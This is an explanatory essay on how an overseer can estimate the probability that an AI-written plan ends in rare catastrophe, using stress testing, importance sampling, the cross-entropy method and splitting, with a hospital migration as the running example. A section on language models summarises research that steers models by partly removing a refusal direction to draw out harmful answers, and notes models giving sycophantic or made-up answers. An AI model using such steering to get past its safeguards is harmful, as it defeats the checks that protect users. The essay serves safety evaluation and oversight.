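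At each step the opponent chooses a disturbance, which is a value for whatever the simulator would normally leave to chance. In an aviation test this might be the wind or another pilot's turn, and in the hospital it would be whether a safeguard works. The opponent cannot change the plan and doesn't need to know how the plan works inside.

The reward combines failure with likelihood:

- during the run, the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance;
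- at the end, a fixed bonus if the run failed;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a path with a higher total during the run is more likely. For the hospital, the miss distance could be 10 for each safeguard that still works, and the bonus for losing the records could be 0.

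| Safeguards that fail | Log-probability | Miss penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −40 | −40.4 |
| 1 | −2.6 | −30 | −32.6 |
| 2 | −4.8 | −20 | −24.8 |
| 3 | −7.0 | −10 | −17.0 |
| 4 | −9.2 | 0 | −9.2 |

Each further failure raises the total, which guides the opponent towards the catastrophe before it has ever caused one. If the penalty were only 1 for each working safeguard, a run with no failures would score −4.4 and the catastrophe −9.2, so the opponent would do best by leaving every safeguard working. Lee and colleagues therefore require the gap between the bonus and the penalty to be large enough that the opponent always puts causing a failure ahead of finding a likelier one.

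The search algorithm decides which disturbances to try. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of the seeds it has tried. At each point already in the tree, it usually picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that has followed that seed, N is the number of visits to that point and n is the number of times it has chosen that seed there. The second term favours seeds that it has seldom tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. The algorithm adds new seeds gradually, and with the settings in the aviation tests it would have tried about 25 at a given point after 100 visits. On reaching a point outside the tree, it adds that point, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the total reward to update Q along the path. At the end, it returns the best path from any of its runs.

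Other algorithms can also search for the dangerous branch. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to choose disturbances for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In one scenario it needed 800,000 simulator steps, compared with 491 million for tree search. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the tree-search figure is the average for a single run multiplied by 100 to allow for runs that find nothing. In an easier scenario, tree search needed only about twice as many steps as the network, even after this adjustment.

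### A test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system then under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. They counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and used the distance at closest approach as the miss distance. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. The opponent controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

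A statistical model of US air traffic, based on radar data, supplied 100 starting positions for two aircraft. The opponent had 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps for each encounter, and it found a near-collision in 18 of the 100. In a separate test with three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, it found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The researchers also gave tree search and plain sampling equal computing time on the two-aircraft problem. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while plain sampling found none.

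One of the three-aircraft failures was a problem the designers could act on. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they followed the same climb rate and drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this and was working on the problem. Many of the other failures depended on pilots flying in ways they rarely do.

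This is good evidence that a directed search can reach failures that plain sampling misses. The number of rollouts is a reason for caution about the hospital, where the overseer can run only 1,000 in total, while the aviation opponent had 2,000 for each two-aircraft encounter. Searching over the hospital's four safeguards is a much smaller problem, but a realistic plan would have many more chance nodes.

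### Why a search gives no probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure, but its success rate can easily be mistaken for an estimate of the probability of failure.

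The 18% in the aviation test is the share of starting positions from which an opponent caused a near-collision. Lee and colleagues also report that in about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about 0.017% of the time, a rate roughly a thousand times lower. When Lipkis and Agogino applied AST to a version for small drones, their trained opponent caused a near-collision in 97% of runs, which measures how well they had trained it.

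The path that the search returns may account for only a small part of the total risk. If the tree has distinct paths with known probabilities, the probability of the likeliest dangerous path is a lower bound on the total, but the total can be much higher. For example, if the planner has divided the hospital's catastrophe into 1,000 equally likely paths by the minute of the last failure, an overseer who used the probability of the one path returned would underestimate the risk a thousandfold. Where disturbances vary continuously, as with a pilot's turn rate, the search reports a probability density, which can rank paths but doesn't give a lower bound on the total.

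The standard way to improve an AI model's worst behaviour is to find an input that causes it and train the model on that input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead propose estimating the combined probability of all such inputs, including those that no search has found. The two tasks can still help each other. For example, a search that has found many failures can suggest how to alter the probabilities for an estimate.

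A search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the risk. The rule of three requires independent rollouts, but an opponent chooses each run based on the earlier ones, so a thousand unsuccessful runs may all be variations on one idea. The aviation search found no near-collision in 82 of the encounters, and Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the algorithm missed one.

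Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possibilities. One is to find the largest gap between the sequences of disturbances already tried. Another is to stop the search when extra runs add little coverage. These methods help the overseer decide when to stop, but they don't measure how probable the untried sequences are. An overseer who also wants a bound on the probability of failure has to set aside some plain rollouts. If the overseer kept 500 of the 1,000 for this and found no failures in them, the upper bound would be 0.006 instead of 0.003.

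### How searches go wrong

An opponent that has found one failure can easily use the rest of its search to refine that failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises search methods for converging on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports that adaptive stress testing tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find failures that no system could have avoided. For the hospital, the overseer could exclude each failure after it is found and run the search again, or reward the opponent for trying something new.

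If failure is defined too broadly, a search can return failures that the system could not have avoided. In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, and the car's designers could not tell from the result what to improve. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues recommend counting only collisions the car is responsible for, though this requires a formal definition of blame.

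Lee and colleagues avoid the question of blame by comparing two systems. They run both on the same seeds and reward the opponent for making the first fail while the second stays safe. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of those 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. These 28 came from 10 starting positions. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths, from 22 starting positions, that led to a near-collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The hospital's overseer could compare moving the records with leaving them where they are, which would exclude an earthquake that destroys both databases.

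Implausible disturbances are harder to deal with. The likelihood term in the reward is meant to discourage them, but it depends on the simulator's probabilities being accurate. Some of the aviation failures required one aircraft to accelerate suddenly towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early alerts that would have warned the pilots. Discarding every strange-looking failure would still be a mistake, because a real catastrophe may look just as strange beforehand.

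The opponent also needs some sign that it is getting closer to the harm. Without a miss distance, every harmless run gets the same penalty, so the search has little to guide it until it happens on the harm. For example, if a step runs only when a record number equals one value out of a million, a guess that is off by one gives the same result as a guess that is off by a thousand. Symbolic execution would find the value at once if the condition were readable. In other cases, a predictor trained on the failures of weaker agents may provide the missing signal.

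Using a poor miss distance can be worse than using none. If the opponent is rewarded for every safeguard that fails, it will move away from a catastrophe caused by two working safeguards interfering with each other. This can happen, for example, when the switch back to the old system starts while the backup is still copying.

### Removing the branch

Once a forced rollout has shown that a step is dangerous, the overseer could try to estimate how often the step will run, or have the planner remove it. The argument for removing it is that the estimate may become inaccurate over time.

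Similarly, many developers would refuse to accept code into a large shared project if it contained a command that erases a disk, even behind a condition that is always false. Running the program once is safe because the command never executes, but someone might later change the condition without noticing what depends on it.

This became an argument about AI in a debate over *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wants to estimate how often a model's output would be catastrophic by understanding the model's structure, which could be far quicker than sampling. The formal version of this goal averages over inputs drawn uniformly at random. One reply, from 2026, is that an accurate estimate for a fixed set of inputs leaves the model vulnerable to anyone who knows how deployment will differ from testing. The difference might be a sensor that reports one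 more digit, or a secret signal that the testers never tried. On this view, it is better to remove the dangerous mechanism than to show that it rarely runs. Wu and Hilton, also at ARC, argue for studying rare outputs for a related reason, that a change in the inputs can make a model's worst behaviour much more likely.

Suppose the hospital's plan deletes the archive, a loss of 1,000,000 units, if the old database is offline. This currently happens in one run in a billion, so the expected loss is 0.001 units, too little to matter. If the hospital later starts taking that database offline for maintenance, and one run in a hundred coincides with it, the expected loss rises to 10,000 units. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of that change adds 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10 units of expected loss, which equals the plan's benefit.

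But nearly every useful plan contains some step that would be dangerous if misapplied. Moving the records means writing to a live database and eventually switching off the old one. Restoring the backup is a safeguard, but at the wrong moment it would overwrite a day of new prescriptions. An overseer who removed every step that could cause harm would have no plan left, and removing the restore step would make the plan less safe. Even for ordinary software, some security specialists want to flag all dangerous code, while others give priority to code that an attacker could reach.

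Removing a step makes most sense when it contributes little. The hospital doesn't need to delete its archive just because a database is offline, so the planner can drop that step while losing almost nothing. If the plan does need a step, the planner can often make a mistake recoverable by renaming the archive instead of deleting it, or by having a technician confirm the restore. How long the plan will stay in use also matters. A harmless-looking branch has more chances to become active if the hospital group reuses and edits the plan for years than if the plan runs once, tonight, when its surroundings have little time to change.

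A trained model is harder to fix than a written plan, because nobody can simply find the offending line and delete it. Further training on sampled behaviour can't directly target a mechanism that none of the samples trigger. Removing the mechanism would require understanding and editing the model itself, and the structural explanations ARC is looking for might help with that.

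## Estimating a rare catastrophe by importance sampling

If a plan needs a dangerous step, the overseer has to estimate how often that step will end in catastrophe. Forcing the step to run doesn't help, because that overrides the chance nodes that determine how likely catastrophe is. Importance sampling changes the probabilities at the chance nodes but still recovers the original probability of catastrophe. The overseer draws rollouts from a proposal distribution, which makes catastrophe common. To correct for this, the overseer counts each catastrophe as a fraction of one, equal to the rollout's original probability divided by its probability under the proposal distribution.

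### Correcting for the altered probabilities

Let P(x) be the actual probability of a path x through the tree and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let c(x) be 1 if the path ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is

p = Σ P(x) c(x),

summed over all paths. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over paths drawn from Q. The ratio in brackets, W(x) = P(x)/Q(x), is the importance weight. The overseer can therefore draw N rollouts from the proposal and calculate

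p̂ = (1/N) Σ W(xᵢ) c(xᵢ).

Each term in this sum has an expected value of p, so the estimate is unbiased whichever proposal the overseer chose. Any one batch can give an estimate far from p, but the average over many batches approaches p.

The division requires the proposal's support, the set of paths with Q(x) above zero, to include every path that could happen and would end in catastrophe. Paths that end safely add nothing to the sum, so the proposal can leave them out. If the overseer's proposal gave zero probability to the hospital's backup failing, no rollout would lose the records, and the estimate would be zero however many rollouts the overseer drew.

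The weights are easy to calculate because any node the overseer hasn't altered contributes the same factor to P and Q, and these factors cancel. The overseer therefore needs the actual probabilities only at the nodes it alters. Any error in those probabilities carries over into the estimate, but the overseer can correct it without running new rollouts. If it later learns that each safeguard fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, it only has to recalculate the weights.

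### The hospital's four safeguards

Suppose the overseer raises each safeguard's probability of failing from 0.1 to 0.5. All four now fail in 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 of rollouts, or one in sixteen. Each of these catastrophes has a weight of

0.0001 / 0.0625 = 0.0016.

In 1,000 rollouts the overseer should see about 62 catastrophes, and 62 × 0.0016 / 1,000 is close to the true value of 0.0001.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on its second moment, the average squared contribution of a rollout. Here it is 0.0625 × 0.0016², which is 16 times p². The relative error after N rollouts is

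√((second moment / p² − 1) / N) = √(15 / 1,000) ≈ 12%.

Under plain sampling every weight is 1, so the second moment is p and the ratio is 10,000 instead of 16. The relative error is then 316%, and reducing it to 12% would take about 667,000 rollouts.

An error of 12% is small enough for a decision. The overseer would estimate the expected loss at roughly 100 units, plus or minus 24, against a benefit of 10, and reject the plan. Raising the failure probabilities more would reduce the error further.

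| Failure probability in the proposal | Expected catastrophes in 1,000 rollouts | Weight of each | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (plain sampling) | 0.1 | 1 | 316% |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 0.012 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 0.0016 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 240 | 0.00042 | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 656 | 0.00015 | 2.3% |

### The ideal proposal

If the overseer raised the failure probabilities all the way to 1, every rollout would be a catastrophe with a weight of 0.0001, and the estimate would be exact. This is an instance of a general result. The best possible proposal is

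Q*(x) = P(x) c(x) / p.

The ideal sampling distribution draws only catastrophes, each in proportion to its actual probability. Every rollout then has weight p, the probability of a catastrophe, so the estimate has no variance and a single rollout would be enough, as *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer et al., 2005) points out.

The formula contains p, the number the overseer is trying to find, and using it also requires knowing in advance which paths end in catastrophe. We can write down the ideal proposal for the hospital only because we invented the plan and know there is exactly one way to lose the records. In a real plan, an overseer who set every failure probability to 1 would miss any catastrophe that happens while a safeguard is working.

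The ideal proposal is still useful as a guide. Taken one chance node at a time, it multiplies each outcome's actual probability by

(chance of catastrophe after this outcome) / (chance of catastrophe before it).

After three safeguards have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, and it rises to 1 if the fourth also fails. The ideal proposal therefore multiplies the fourth safeguard's failure probability by the ratio of the new chance to the old, which changes it from 0.1 to 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1. At a node that does not affect the chance of catastrophe, the ratio is 1, so the proposal should keep the node's original probabilities.

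### Altering nodes that do not matter

Suppose the plan has 40 more chance nodes, such as whether a particular member of staff logs in during the move. Each has an unusual outcome with probability 0.1, and none of them affects the records. The overseer doesn't know this and raises all 40 to 0.5 along with the safeguards. Each irrelevant node multiplies the second moment by

0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5 = 0.02 + 1.62 = 1.64.

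Forty of them multiply it by 1.64⁴⁰, which is about 400 million. With 1,000 rollouts, the relative error rises from 12% to about 250,000%. Getting it back to 12% would take more than 400 billion rollouts, so the overseer would have done far better with plain sampling.

In reality, about four of the 40 unusual outcomes occur in a run, but under this proposal about 20 do. The weight of a run with exactly 20 is multiplied by 0.2²⁰ × 1.8²⁰, or roughly one billionth. The multiplier still averages 1 over all possible runs, but nearly all of that average comes from runs so rare under the proposal that the overseer will not see one. The estimate is therefore unbiased but nearly always much too low, and in about two batches out of three it would be less than a thousandth of the true probability.

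Small alterations increase the second moment much less. Raising the 40 nodes to 0.15 instead of 0.5 would only about double it. But an overseer who doesn't know which nodes matter can't use only small alterations, because they would hardly make the catastrophe more common.

This weakness is well known. Rubinstein and Glynn (2009), in *How to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality of Likelihood Ratios*, say the usual advice is to avoid importance sampling entirely in high-dimensional problems, those with many random quantities. They offer a screening method as a partial remedy, which for the hospital would mean picking out the four safeguards and leaving the other 40 nodes at their actual probabilities. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, note that most work on rare events considers only low-dimensional cases.

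### The cross-entropy method

The overseer can also use rollouts to learn which nodes to alter. The cross-entropy method starts from a family of possible proposals, for example all those that give each safeguard some fixed probability of failing. It looks for the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal. It needs a score for how close each run came to catastrophe, and it proceeds in rounds:

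1. Draw a batch of rollouts from the current proposal, starting with the actual probabilities.
2. Rank the runs by score and set a threshold that about the best-scoring tenth of them reach.
3. For each node, find how often each outcome occurred among the runs that reached the threshold, counting each run in proportion to its weight. These frequencies become the new proposal.
4. Repeat until the threshold is catastrophe itself, then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and estimate p from that.

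For the hospital, the score can be the number of safeguards that failed. The table shows what the method would do on average with 100 rollouts per round.

| Round | Failure probability used | Failures needed to reach the threshold | Updated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 4 | 1.00 |

In the first round, for instance, a given safeguard fails in 10% of runs and at least one fails in 34.4%. Among the runs with at least one failure, a given safeguard has failed in 0.1/0.344, or 29%. The probabilities for the 40 irrelevant nodes would stay at 0.1, apart from random error, because their outcomes are no more common in the high-scoring runs than in the others.

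The last update gives the ideal proposal, but it would be a poor choice if the plan had another route to catastrophe. An overseer who stopped at 0.76 and ran the remaining 600 rollouts at that value would have a relative error of about 6%.

De Boer and colleagues tried the method on a network of five links with random lengths. They estimated the probability, about 1.3 in 100,000, that the shortest route across it would be longer than 2 units. They used five rounds of 1,000 runs to find a proposal, then 100,000 further runs to get an estimate with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million runs and roughly 2,000 times as much computing time for the same accuracy. The method largely identified on its own which links needed little change. It raised the average length of two links to around five and seven times their actual values, but raised another only from 0.1 to 0.129.

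Like adaptive stress testing, the method depends on a graded score. If each run is marked only as a failure or a success, the overseer has to draw plain rollouts until it has seen enough failures to fit a proposal, which is the sampling the method is meant to avoid. The method can also concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another.

### Proposals that depend on the state

For some plans, no proposal works well if it gives each kind of event the same probability every time it could occur. Suppose the hospital's plan retries a step every night for 200 nights, with a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe each time, for a total probability of about 0.02. If the overseer raises the nightly chance to 0.5, only about one rollout in 1,000 gets past the tenth night. A batch of 1,000 rollouts would then cover little more than the first ten nights and usually give an estimate near 0.001, about a twentieth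 of the true value. The ideal proposal spreads the catastrophes evenly over the 200 nights, so its nightly probability has to rise as fewer nights remain, from about 1/200 on the first night to 1/100 halfway through and 1 on the last.

This problem came up in P-CIRCA, an early planner that verified its plans by importance sampling. P-CIRCA is a probabilistic version of CIRCA, a real-time control system. Its verifier simulates each plan and accepts it if the probability of failure appears to be below a set threshold. The verifier built on one for CIRCA described in *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Musliner, 2002). It drew plain rollouts and checked after each one whether it had enough evidence to stop. Some failures were so rare that seeing even one could take 10¹² rollouts, so *Improving Trust Estimates in Planning Domains with Rare Failure Events*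 (Potts, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding importance sampling.

P-CIRCA's plans often contain loops, in which the system returns to the same state with less time left. The verifier could alter the probability of each transition but had to use the same altered probability on every pass through the loop. Potts and colleagues proposed unrolling the loop for a limited number of passes, 100 in their example, so that each way of failing within those passes has its own altered probability. Their example uses the same numbers as the 200 nights above. By their calculations, unrolling reduced the error for all three altered probabilities they considered, though they say this would not hold for every setting. They had not yet tested unrolling on the planner itself.

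They also argue that when a plan has no loops, altering its transitions one at a time is enough to produce the ideal proposal. In their proof, they wrongly assume that a graph without loops never has more paths than connections. A chain of twenty forks that each rejoin can have 80 connections and more than a million paths. The conclusion still holds, because the node-by-node rule for the ideal proposal works on any graph without loops.

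Unrolling a plan soon becomes impractical because the number of states grows exponentially with depth. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* instead trains a neural network that takes the simulation's current state and returns the altered probabilities for the next step. The weight of a run is the product, over its steps, of each disturbance's actual probability divided by its altered one. The table gives the average error of three methods on four simulated systems, each with a failure probability between 2 and 7 in 100,000. In this comparison, the cross-entropy method used the same altered probabilities at every step.

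| System | Steps | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crossing | 100 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

On the F-16, the network learned to distort the roll angle reading just before the aircraft would pull up from a dive, when an error delays the manoeuvre most. A proposal distribution that is the same at every step can't concentrate errors at that moment.

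These are good results for runs of up to 200 steps. However, the reference values, which came from 10 million plain rollouts, are uncertain by 4% to 7%, so the smallest errors in the table may be partly errors in the reference. Each estimate also used 50,000 rollouts, fifty times the hospital's budget, and the training relied on a graded measure of how close each run came to failing.

### Learning from weaker agents

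Uesato and colleagues built a proposal in 2018 without a graded score. Their trained agent, a simulated humanoid, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a test as long as its training would have produced only two or three falls, too few to learn from. But earlier versions of the agent had fallen often, and the researchers used the existing records of those falls to train a neural network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting condition x, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

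The tester can choose only the starting condition, which changes the best proposal. The second moment of the estimate is now

Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x),

and the choice of Q that minimises it, among those that add up to 1, is proportional to P(x)√f(x). A starting position that is 100 times as likely to lead to a fall should be oversampled only tenfold. The square root matters a great deal. If every start has some chance of failing, a proposal proportional to P(x)f(x) has a second moment of exactly p, no better than plain sampling. It draws low-risk starts so seldom that the occasional failure from one of them has an enormous weight. When the tester controls all the randomness, f(x) is always 0 or 1, the square root makes no difference, and the rule gives the ideal proposal described earlier.

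To sample from this proposal, the tester picks a start at random with its actual probability, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise picks again. The agent runs only from the starts that the tester keeps, which saves time because consulting the predictor is much faster than running a simulation. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictor is wrong, as long as f(x) is never zero where failure is possible. If the predictor overstates every probability by the same factor, the weights don't change, so a predictor trained on clumsy agents can be useful for a capable one if it ranks the starts correctly.

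The predictor also speeds up the search for a single failure. The tester draws 1,000 starting conditions for a simulated racing car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. Across five agents of each kind, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from about 1,000 to 5 for the car and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. The median reductions were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. Including 70 minutes to train the predictor, the humanoid search was 61 times faster.

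The reduction in episodes was smaller for estimating the probability of failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to its likelihood, while a search can stop at the first failure. To come within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, the car's estimate took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 (a 14-fold reduction), and the humanoid's took 15,000 instead of 510,000 (34-fold). The hospital's overseer would have the resources to run the first of these tests but not the second.

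Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of plain testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so a tester could only have picked one of those at random. With importance sampling, the researchers soon identified the weaker versions and picked one that fell less than a third as often as a random pick would have. Taking the most recent version would not have been safe either, because reliability did not improve steadily over training.

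The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in similar ways. They did for the car and the humanoid, where the same awkward bend or posture was hard for every version of the agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inadequate if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents. They also warn that if the predictor underrates the danger of some starts, a small batch will often give too low an estimate.

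The assumption is harder to defend for a system that writes plans. A weak planner might lose the hospital's records by forgetting to make a backup. A strong one would always make the backup, but it might fail because of a recovery step too complex for the weak planner to have written. A predictor trained on the forgotten backups would direct the overseer to the wrong part of the tree.

### A steered model as the proposal

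A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same request in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a given request is harmful.

They first showed that this probability is often above zero for models that look safe. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and 10,000 answers with the tokens drawn at random. Another model judged the answers.

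| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Taking more samples can change which model looks safer. The larger Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more.

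The right-hand column probably overstates the danger somewhat, because the judge can be wrong. A judge that mistook one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one would wrongly flag 63% of perfectly safe requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Some of the rise is also due to switching from greedy decoding to random sampling. Even so, one answer per request is clearly a poor guide to what a model might do over thousands.

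Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples required a proposal that often gives harmful answers, in much the same words as the original model would use. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, provided one. The difference between the model's average activity on a set of harmful requests and its average on a set of harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model less likely to refuse, without retraining.

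The weight of an answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Each of these is a product over all the tokens, so an answer of several hundred tokens has the same problem as the hospital plan with its 40 irrelevant nodes. Angell and colleagues limit the growth of the weights either by blending the two models' probabilities at each token or by having the steered model write only the opening of the answer and the original model write the rest. With the second method, every token after the switch has the same probability in both products, so those probabilities cancel. This method suits harmful answers well because a model that has begun to comply will often continue.

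They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switch point. They then compared estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request with estimates from 10,000 unsteered ones, and the two generally agreed. They report that steering reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

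The comparison is least convincing for the smallest probabilities. When the probability is 1 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 plain answers contains one harmful answer on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also left out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Some of the reported estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too small to check with any practical amount of plain sampling.

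The probabilities depended heavily on wording. A different model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 10 million to 28%. An accurate estimate for one request can therefore be far off for a slightly different one.

Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for many requests, then calculate how likely a new set is to include a very risky one. If a fraction F of requests have a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a risk above t is 1 − Fⁿ. Estimates from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings predicted this chance well for the other 70%. They describe the split as random, so rewordings of the same request probably fell in both groups. That would make this test easier than predicting the risk of wholly new requests.

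### From single answers to long plans

Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. They suggest extending the method to conversations by multiplying the weights of all the model's turns. The formula is correct, but the second moment can grow with every turn. If each step of a plan multiplies it by 1.1, 200 steps multiply it by almost 200 million. Switching to the original model early would limit the weights, but a catastrophe that depends on several unlikely choices far apart would still be nearly as rare.

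A longer interaction also needs a model of everyone and everything that responds to the system. Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user for conversations. For the hospital, the simulator would have to model the databases, the staff and the network. If it generates responses in the same way under both distributions, their probabilities cancel out of the weights, but as with plain rollouts, the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation.

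Judging a sampled plan also takes much more work than judging an answer. An overseer can often recognise a harmful answer by reading it, but a plan that would lose a hospital's records may read like any other, so the overseer has to follow it to its end to find out.

The most important difference is what the probability describes. Steering changes what the model writes, so it can help estimate how often a planner would produce a dangerous plan. The hospital's overseer already has a plan and wants to know how often it would end in catastrophe. The randomness is in the backup, the comparison, the switch and the technician, and steering the planner would not make any of them fail more often, so the overseer has to alter the chance nodes in the simulator. Steering becomes relevant again if the plan calls on an AI system while it runs, because that system's choices are then chance nodes too.

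Steering also requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, which an outside overseer may not have. For the simulator's chance nodes, the overseer must be able to set the probabilities and know their true values. If it can't do both but can restart the simulation from a saved point, it can use splitting to estimate the probability of catastrophe without importance weights.

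## Estimating a rare catastrophe in stages

In splitting, every chance outcome keeps its actual probability. When a run gets part of the way to catastrophe, the overseer saves it and restarts it from that point several times, so later runs begin closer to the harm. Like importance sampling, the method dates from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015).

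The overseer needs a severity score, which rises as a run approaches catastrophe, and a series of levels, which are the scores a run must reach to pass each stage. Suppose the hospital's safeguards come into play one after another: the backup, the comparison, the switch and then the technician. The score can be the number that have failed in a row. The overseer then works through these steps:

1. Start 250 runs from the beginning of the plan and stop each one once the backup has either worked or failed.
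2. Discard the runs in which the backup worked. About 25 runs, a tenth of the total, will remain.
3. Copy the remaining runs until there are 250 again, and restart each copy from its saved point with fresh random draws.
4. Do the same for the comparison, the switch and the technician.
5. Multiply the fractions of runs that passed the four stages.

The multiplication works because a run can reach a level only by passing all the earlier ones:

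p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × P(level 4, given level 3).

If 27, 22, 25 and 28 runs pass, the estimate is 0.108 × 0.088 × 0.1 × 0.112, or about 0.000106. The true value is 0.0001.

Each fraction has a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 250) = 0.036, so the relative error of the product is

√(1.036⁴ − 1) ≈ 39%.

Plain sampling would need about 66,000 rollouts to match the staged estimate's error of 39%. Importance sampling with every failure probability raised to 0.5 reduces the error to 12% with 1,000 rollouts. But an error of 39% is small enough to reject the plan, because the estimate would be within a factor of about two of the true value 95% of the time, and the plan breaks even at a probability ten times lower.

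The error is larger with this method, but the overseer doesn't have to alter the simulator's probabilities or even know them. It only has to save a run and restart it. The 40 irrelevant chance nodes that ruined the importance-sampling estimate also don't harm this one, because it uses no weights that they could distort.

Splitting works well for very small probabilities. If each stage has a probability of 0.1, making the catastrophe ten times rarer adds one stage, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many rollouts. For the rival plan, with nine safeguards and a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, nine stages of 111 runs give a relative error of about 100%. That is accurate enough to decide on approval, because the plan is worth approving at any probability below 8 in a million, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five would still be far below that.

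### Letting the runs set the levels

The hospital's safeguards provide obvious levels, but in many plans the overseer has a score and doesn't know where to put the levels. If they are too far apart, there may be a stage that no run passes, which makes the estimate zero. Adaptive multilevel splitting, developed in the 2000s, sets each level from the scores of the current runs.

Suppose the score is the peak number of patient records without a good copy during a run. The overseer completes 100 runs and ranks them by score. It discards the lowest 25 and sets the level at the highest score among them. To replace each discarded run, it picks one of the other 75 at random, copies it up to the moment it first passed the level, and simulates a new ending from there. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.75. After 32 rounds the product is about 0.0001, and the overseer has used 100 + 32 × 25 = 900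 runs, most of which it simulated only in part.

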